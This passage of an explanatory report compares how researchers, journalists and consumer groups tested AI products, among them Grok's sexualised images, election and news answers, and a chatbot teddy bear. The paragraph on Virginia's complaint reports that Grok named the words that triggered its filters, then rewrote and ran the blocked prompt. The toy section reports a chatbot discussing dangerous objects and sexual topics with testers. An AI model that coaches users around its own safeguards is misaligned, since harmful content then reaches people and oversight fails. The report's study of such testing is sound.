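The quick report and the slower one were useful at different stages. French authorities had already opened an investigation when AI Forensics published on 5 January, but the European Commission ordered documents to be preserved three days after the report, and Ofcom opened its investigation a week after it. The timing doesn't prove that the report influenced either decision. CCDH published too late to inform those decisions, but in time for legal action. A lawsuit filed the day after it published cited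 the analyses by CCDH and the Times (Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*), and Virginia and Oregon cited CCDH's estimate when they sued in November.

Virginia also ran its own small test. According to its complaint, investigators asked Grok why it had blocked a request, and Grok named the words that had triggered its filters, wrote a replacement prompt and carried it out. X's safety team says that people who made such images with the image generator Grok Imagine worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". If Virginia's account is accurate, getting around the safeguards did not always take much effort. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

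By October 2026, Ofcom had still not decided whether X broke the law. To examine how X had assessed the risk of illegal content and dealt with users' reports, it used its legal powers to get information. Outsiders can't see a company's risk assessments, though they can count images. Ofcom had no power to investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because of gaps in how British law covers chatbots.

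### Election answers from the wrong product

The Grok researchers tested a product that the public used, so they avoided an objection that the AI Democracy Projects faced in 2024. This partnership between the newsroom Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton put questions about American elections to several models through their programming interfaces, and election officials and other experts graded the answers. Meta objected that the test had used Llama 2, a model for developers, and that voters would use its Meta AI assistant instead.

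Meta was right that the results could not show how often its assistant misled voters, because an app can answer differently from the model behind it. But the test was relevant to any organisation planning to build a voting assistant on one of these models. Asking the apps a few of the same questions would have shown whether their answers differed enough to matter.

Later in 2024, Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, put questions about the European elections to chatbots that voters could use themselves, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Testing these public chatbots avoids the objection, but the results can go out of date sooner because companies can change their apps at any time.

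### News answers in many countries

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organised a much larger test of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists at public broadcasters in many countries put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and graded the answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing and context.

The shared protocol made the results easier to compare. If each broadcaster had chosen its own questions and its own definition of a serious error, a higher error rate in one country might have meant only that its journalists were stricter. Two people can still apply the same rule differently, so it helps to have graders in different countries mark some of the same answers.

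Human graders could also notice errors that an automated grader might miss, such as a quotation with one word changed or a politician who had left office the week before. But the journalists collected answers in late spring and the report did not come out until October, by which time the companies could have updated their assistants several times. A legislator with a vote in two weeks could repeat the protocol in one country and one language, but not the whole study.

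The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because people who get their news from an assistant may stop visiting their websites. The questions included an instruction to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which most people wouldn't add. That made it easier for journalists to check the answers against their sources, but the error rates may not apply to ordinary questions.

### Why a few conversations can get a toy withdrawn

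US PIRG, a consumer group, tested a few toys with built-in chatbots in late 2025. One was Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy. It told testers where to find dangerous household objects and discussed sexual topics with them. FoloToy suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. The bear went back on sale after FoloToy said it had improved the safeguards.

Parents expect a toy never to say such things to a child, so one well-recorded case was enough. If the test had been misleading, FoloToy would have lost some revenue, but leaving a dangerous toy on sale could have hurt a child.

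The same conversations can't show how often the toy does this, because adults steered them towards dangerous subjects. Even in a random sample of ten children's conversations, if one went badly wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. To estimate a rate, the testers would need recordings of how children really talk to the toy, which are hard to get for good privacy reasons.

A company may respond that the testers pushed the toy into misbehaving. This objection is weaker for a toy than for most products, since children ask strange questions and repeat them. The testers can strengthen their case by publishing the whole conversation, so parents can judge whether their own child might have said the same things.

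### What made the tests usable

The table compares the five main cases. The last column is a judgement about which limit matters most to a policymaker.

| Test | Best use | What helped | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics on Grok | Showing that the images were common while regulators were deciding what to do | Publication within three days | No basis for a total |
| CCDH on Grok | Estimating a total for public posts | A random sample and a known number of posts | Possible classification errors |
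| AI Democracy Projects on elections | Warning about what the models say without an app's additions | Election officials as graders | Not the products that most voters use |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC on news | Comparing assistants across countries | A shared protocol | Months of work |
| US PIRG on toys | Showing that a toy on sale can say dangerous things | Conversations that parents can easily understand | No rate |

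Openness helped with the Grok estimates too. Anyone can repeat the calculation using CCDH's counts, and Bouchaud named his classifier and described what he asked it to identify. Neither group could safely publish the images of children, so readers have to trust their manual checks. AI Forensics reported other suspect material, from private Grok conversations, to French regulators and to Point de Contact, an organisation that handles reports of child abuse images. These organisations could check the material independently without exposing the victims again.

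None of the testers needed the company's approval to publish, but they were not necessarily neutral. CCDH's chief executive called Grok "a factory for the production of sexual abuse material", and Musk had already sued the organisation. Bouchaud's report was easier to separate from advocacy because it offered no legal assessment and AI Forensics put its policy recommendations in another document.

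### Tools for groups without programmers

Groups that know a subject well but have no one who can write software can test AI models with Weval, a free platform from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Users write questions and describe in ordinary language what a good answer should contain. Weval then puts the questions to several models and uses language models to grade the answers. A tenants' association could, for example, write 40 questions about eviction and require each answer to give the correct notice period.

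This makes a comparison much quicker, but a person still has to check the required answers and a sample of the grades. Meta's objection to the election test also applies here, because the platform reaches models through programming interfaces. Any questions the association publishes on the platform could also end up in a model's training data.
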